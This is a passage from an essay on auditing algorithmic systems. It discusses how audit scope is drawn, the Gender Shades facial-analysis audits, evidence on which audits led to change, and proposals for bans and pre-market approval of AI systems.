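Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. But an auditor who can change the scope after seeing the data can also choose the verdict. A reasonable compromise is to set aside some of the audit's hours, perhaps a fifth, for open-ended investigation. The auditor would date every change to the scope and report unplanned findings separately from the verdict. The insurer should still have to respond to those findings, but the auditor would need to use new applicants to confirm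 any pattern found this way.

Long lists also encourage people to tick boxes. Raji and colleagues note that checklists have improved safety in aviation but that people can apply them blindly, and they advise against yes-or-no questions. A vendor can answer "Have you considered bias?" with one word, but it has to explain what it did to answer "How did you check whether gaps in employment lower a woman's score?" Lam and colleagues add that companies could study published criteria and prepare for the audit without improving the system, though they don't consider this an immediate concern. Auditors can make such preparation harder by publishing the criteria but keeping the test CVs secret.

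The process also takes time. In the trials by Kim and colleagues, 11 people gave interviews of one to two hours each, and some without a technical background struggled with the questions. One of the experts could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with volunteering for outside assurance. Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting is a burden, especially for small teams already short of time for the audit itself.

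A one-page statement takes much less work, because it mostly records decisions that the auditor has to make anyway. People are also more likely to read it. Two of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level, so they are likely to miss an exclusion on page 40.

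## What scoping cannot settle

The scope statement for CV Ranker starts from the insurer's question of whether to keep using the tool. An applicant might have asked instead why a job answering calls depends on a CV at all. Critics of relying on clear scopes argue that drawing a scope is a political act, that an audit can answer its own question and miss the more important one, and that a finding has no effect unless somebody acts on it.

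### Who draws the scope

Geiger and colleagues object on political grounds that every audit has to leave something out, and that what the auditor leaves out determines whose complaints the result can support. People who disagree about a system often disagree about the institution that uses it, so no boundary is neutral between them. Auditors tend to take the boundary from a regulator or a client, and the people the system is used to judge rarely have a say. The result can then look like a neutral measurement even though it rests on one side's view of the problem.

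Even choices that look technical can be disputed. To compare error rates by race, an auditor can use the race people report, their skin colour, or an observer's judgement of their race from photographs. Skin colour is the easiest to standardise but does not match racial identity neatly, and an observer's judgement depends on the observer's culture.

Geiger and colleagues borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between "matters of fact" and "matters of concern". An auditor who wants to settle a fact uses a standard method to answer one question, such as whether a screener meets the four-fifths rule. If the aim is instead to open a dispute, the auditor treats the question itself as unsettled and gives people evidence they can use to argue about what the system is for and whether anyone should run it.

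After a viral post showed that Twitter's photo-cropping software tended to cut out Black faces, the company held a competition for outsiders to test it. Entrants found similar biases against people who were elderly, disabled or heavy, and against images containing Arabic script. An audit limited to race could have confirmed the original complaint but would have missed all of these.

Geiger and colleagues judge four cases by two standards. The first is whether the audit satisfied people's concerns, either by finding no fault or by getting faults fixed. Only *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of facial analysis software, met it, while the audits of COMPAS and pymetrics and the attempts to audit ShotSpotter did not. The second is whether the audit left the public better able to hold companies and institutions to account. By that standard, they count three successes and one partial success, the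 COMPAS audit, which inspired far more research on fairness measures than efforts at accountability.

The second standard is rather easy to meet. ShotSpotter counts as a success partly because the company's secrecy motivated activists. Pymetrics counts because the controversy led an academic conference to adopt new disclosure rules and state that it does not endorse the products in its papers. Neither outcome did much for residents or job applicants. But Geiger and colleagues seem right that an audit can settle a fact only where people already agree on the standard, the method and the purpose of the system.

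Ragnedda and Ruiu propose bringing some of the dispute into the audit itself, through a "power test" of four questions. For CV Ranker, an auditor might answer them as follows:

- **Who defined the problem?** The auditor records who decided to score CVs, which alternatives the insurer considered, such as a short phone test for everyone, and what would happen without the tool.
- **Who controls the system?** The auditor finds out who owns the model and the data, and whether the insurer could change vendors without losing its records.
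- **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** The insurer saves its recruiters' time, but applicants may spend their evenings rewriting CVs to suit the software. Ragnedda and Ruiu count such costs as part of the system's performance.
- **Who can contest the decision?** The auditor checks whether a rejected applicant can see the relevant information, correct a mistake and reach a person with the authority to reconsider before someone else gets the job.

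To answer the first question, the developer of the health-care algorithm would have had to justify using cost as a measure of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want the people a system affects to influence its goals before anyone uses it. They think institutions could add the test to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, without a new regulator.

The insurer can clearly fail the last question, because the auditor can find out whether applicants ever reach a person. The other questions mostly call for disclosure, so the insurer could admit that it set the goal alone and considered no alternatives, and then carry on as before. Participation also has drawbacks. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warns in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that involving affected communities can ask the most of people with the fewest resources while making the company look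 legitimate.

Another option is to give the choice to a permanent body. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that creating auditing standards can do harm by multiplying inconsistent rules that nobody follows, and proposes a board that would keep methods up to date. A board might well choose better standards than a client would, but people would still disagree about who should sit on it.

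The best reply to the political objection is that every audit has a scope, but outsiders cannot see one that is unwritten. Publishing the scope lets critics challenge it, as they did with the pymetrics audit. This defence is stronger if the auditor publishes a draft before testing, because anyone who objects afterwards can only ask for another audit. Outside comments can improve a draft, as they did with New York's hiring rule, but only if the people affected hear about it and its writers are willing to change it.

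### Gender Shades: a success that left a question open

*Gender Shades* is a good test of the second objection because it achieved what its auditors set out to do. Buolamwini and Gebru examined three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as female or male. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The worst service mislabelled 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no service mislabelled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

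Buolamwini and Gebru blamed training data that did not represent all groups equally. They wanted accuracy to be as similar as possible across groups and as close as possible to 100%. None of the companies disputed the figures, according to Geiger and colleagues, and Microsoft and IBM promised to improve.

In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of these women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%. In 2020 a team including Raji and Gebru published *Saving Face*, which found no significant differences by sex or skin colour in the systems from the original audit.

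None of this settled whether the police should use facial recognition. One technical reason is that the auditors tested whether software could label a person's sex, whereas police typically want to match a face to a name. Better performance at the first task is weak evidence about the second, which NIST tested separately.

The other reason would remain even if the matching were excellent. Geiger and colleagues cite Sarah Hamid, who argues that police use such systems disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods, where they then observe more, record more crime and send more officers. Suppose the software wrongly matches one face in 1,000, whatever the person's race or sex. If the police scan 100,000 faces a week in one neighbourhood and 5,000 in another, they will get about 100 false matches in the first and five in the second. An auditor who compares error rates will find no difference between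 groups. If the developer makes the software ten times more accurate, the first neighbourhood will still have 20 times as many false matches as the second. Its residents may also object to correct matches if the police use them to find out who attended a protest.

The auditors warned in their published answers to common questions that people could abuse "even flawless facial analysis technology", and said citizens should have the chance to decide whether to use it at all. In *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues called their own kind of statistical audit a "low bar".

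The disagreement extends beyond city police. *Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025) reports that US border officers screen asylum seekers with a facial recognition app, and that the Department of Homeland Security has experimented with using the technology to follow migrant children as they grow up. It also reports that the immigration agency ICE used a risk score when deciding whom to detain, and at several points set it so that it would never recommend releasing anyone. An auditor comparing groups would find equal treatment, since the release rate was zero for everybody. The impact ratio could not be calculated, because it would be zero divided by zero. The lawsuit that followed in 2020 concerned due process, not differences between groups.

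It would be unfair to blame an audit for leaving open a question it wasn't designed to answer, and *Gender Shades* provided facts that helped people who were asking that question. Opponents of police surveillance cited the error rates it reported. The audit also gave Buolamwini the standing to testify before Congress in 2019 and, in 2022, to call on the US tax authority to stop using facial recognition.

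An audit can also help a company avoid a ban. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes how several technology companies began to support regulation in 2019, as calls grew to ban facial recognition in policing. Washington State then passed a law with Microsoft's support. According to the paper, the law provided for optional audits and consultation, while many advocates had wanted to stop police use altogether. Brennan and her co-authors all work for AI Now, which favours bans, and they don't show that a ban would have passed without the weaker law. But the case illustrates how an offer to audit a system can replace a decision about whether to allow it.

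A scope can reduce this risk by naming the decision at stake and listing "stop using the system" among the possible outcomes. The auditor can then report how many people the police wrongly stopped and how many crimes the matches helped solve. Elected officials would still have to decide whether the crimes solved justified the stops.

### Which audits have consequences

The third objection is that the people who could act on a finding may ignore it. Birhane and colleagues looked for evidence of what happened after audits. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined work by journalists, campaign groups, public bodies, law firms and consultancies.

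| Auditor | What tended to follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear, with occasional changes to a system | The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image software, withdrew it after an audit |
| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits and changes to systems | In a settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook agreed to stop using an audience tool for housing advertisements |
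| Campaign groups | Court victories, press coverage and suspensions of a technology | The American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping an algorithm's welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
| Public bodies | Fines and new standards | The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Law firms | Large changes when acting for the people harmed, little public evidence when acting for companies | After action by Foxglove, a nonprofit, the UK authorities dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers |
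| Consultancies | Mostly unclear | HireVue announced changes, but only following a complaint to a regulator |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists' audits had the most impact. The comparison favors journalists, though, because it sets two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, against hundreds of ordinary academic papers and omits little-known newspaper investigations that changed nothing. As they acknowledge, academic work can also take years to have an effect.

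The examples are better evidence of how audits lead to change. In most of them, a court, a regulator or a public authority made the change, and the auditor supplied evidence or pressure. Many academics do not seem to have written their audits for such readers. Among academic audits of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mention bias but only 14% mention accountability.

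Birhane and colleagues also found that audits had more impact when they named a specific target and asked for a specific response. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* fits this finding, since the companies named in 2018 had improved greatly by the time Amazon and Kairos were first tested. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five companies, and nobody chose at random which ones to name. By contrast, critics said the HireVue audit was too general to support any particular demand.

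A clear scope helps here, because an auditor who has written down the target, the criterion and what should happen after a failure has already drafted the demand. But a scope doesn't ensure that anyone will enforce it. New York City wrote much of the scope into law, and its enforcement agency still relied on complaints that few people were in a position to make.

Auditors also cannot measure some harms, even when an enforcer is willing to act. Birhane and colleagues give two examples, the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Suppose the police install facial recognition cameras in a square, and some people decide not to attend protests there. An auditor can count the correct and incorrect matches among the people who came, but the system has no record of those who stayed home. A survey might identify some of them, but it could not determine how much fear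 is acceptable in exchange for solving crimes. Diakopoulos adds that some effects become visible only after a long time. For harms like these, Birhane and colleagues think advocates will need arguments about morality and rights.

### Prohibitions and the burden of proof

The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that policymakers should stop treating audits as the main remedy. Its 2023 paper notes that nobody has agreed which harms an auditor should look for, so a company or its auditor can choose the least threatening ones. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were too diffuse. Companies can also treat an audit as a routine business cost, since it does not require them to change what they sell. Meanwhile, audits draw attention away from stronger measures.

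As evidence, AI Now points out that the industry has embraced this approach. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have published their own auditing tools. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called binding rules premature and said, "We support voluntary frameworks like we see at NIST." An industry may support a policy because it is weak or because it is workable, so this support doesn't prove that audits fail, but it is a good reason to ask which policies the companies would have opposed.

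One of the two alternatives the AI Now Institute proposes is to prohibit the most harmful uses. Its *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), published with two other advocacy groups, lists emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. The 2025 report adds others, such as using AI to deny health insurance claims.

A prohibition can be much easier to enforce than a duty to be fair. An inspector can prove that a city has broken a ban on facial recognition in public spaces by finding one camera that uses it, but proving that the same software treats groups unequally may require thousands of records and an agreed measure of error. However, a ban also rules out uses that many people would accept, such as looking for a missing child.

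The other proposal would make companies prove that a system is not harmful before they sell it. AI Now's model is drug approval, which requires manufacturers to complete several stages of testing. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market. The groups say they are not necessarily calling for an equivalent agency for AI, and accept that the process would have to be faster and more flexible than it is for drugs.

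After an inconclusive audit of CV Ranker, the insurer can keep using the scores while the auditor collects more data. If the insurer had to prove the tool harmless first, it would have to wait. That would protect applicants from a bad tool, but it could also keep out a good one indefinitely, because a small employer may never have enough applicants from every group to show that it is harmless. In the meantime, recruiters would read the CVs without having to prove that they are fair themselves.

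Both proposals still depend on someone to check compliance. Suppose a city bans fully automated hiring, and an employer has a recruiter click "confirm" on 300 rejections in ten minutes. To judge whether the recruiter made those decisions, an inspector needs the software's logs and a rule about how much attention a decision requires. A vendor facing a ban on emotion recognition might rename its "enthusiasm" score "communication style", and someone would have to examine what the score measures. Under a system of approval before sale, a regulator has to judge the company's tests, which raises the same questions about versions, data and proxies.

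AI Now largely accepts this. *Zero Trust AI Governance* would require annual assessments with independent audits by third parties with full access to the data. The 2023 paper also contrasts broad audits with inspections such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the algorithms behind Trivago, a travel website. In its examples, regulators checked whether a company had broken a clearly stated rule, and they also considered other evidence, such as testimony from executives. The disagreement is therefore more about whether lawmakers should first decide what to forbid than about whether anyone should examine these systems.

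Those inspections require staff. The AI Now Institute wants every agency that enforces the law against companies using AI to be able to detect and investigate violations itself. As of January 2025, it knew of only two US agencies that could, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By June, both had lost much of the staff who did this work.
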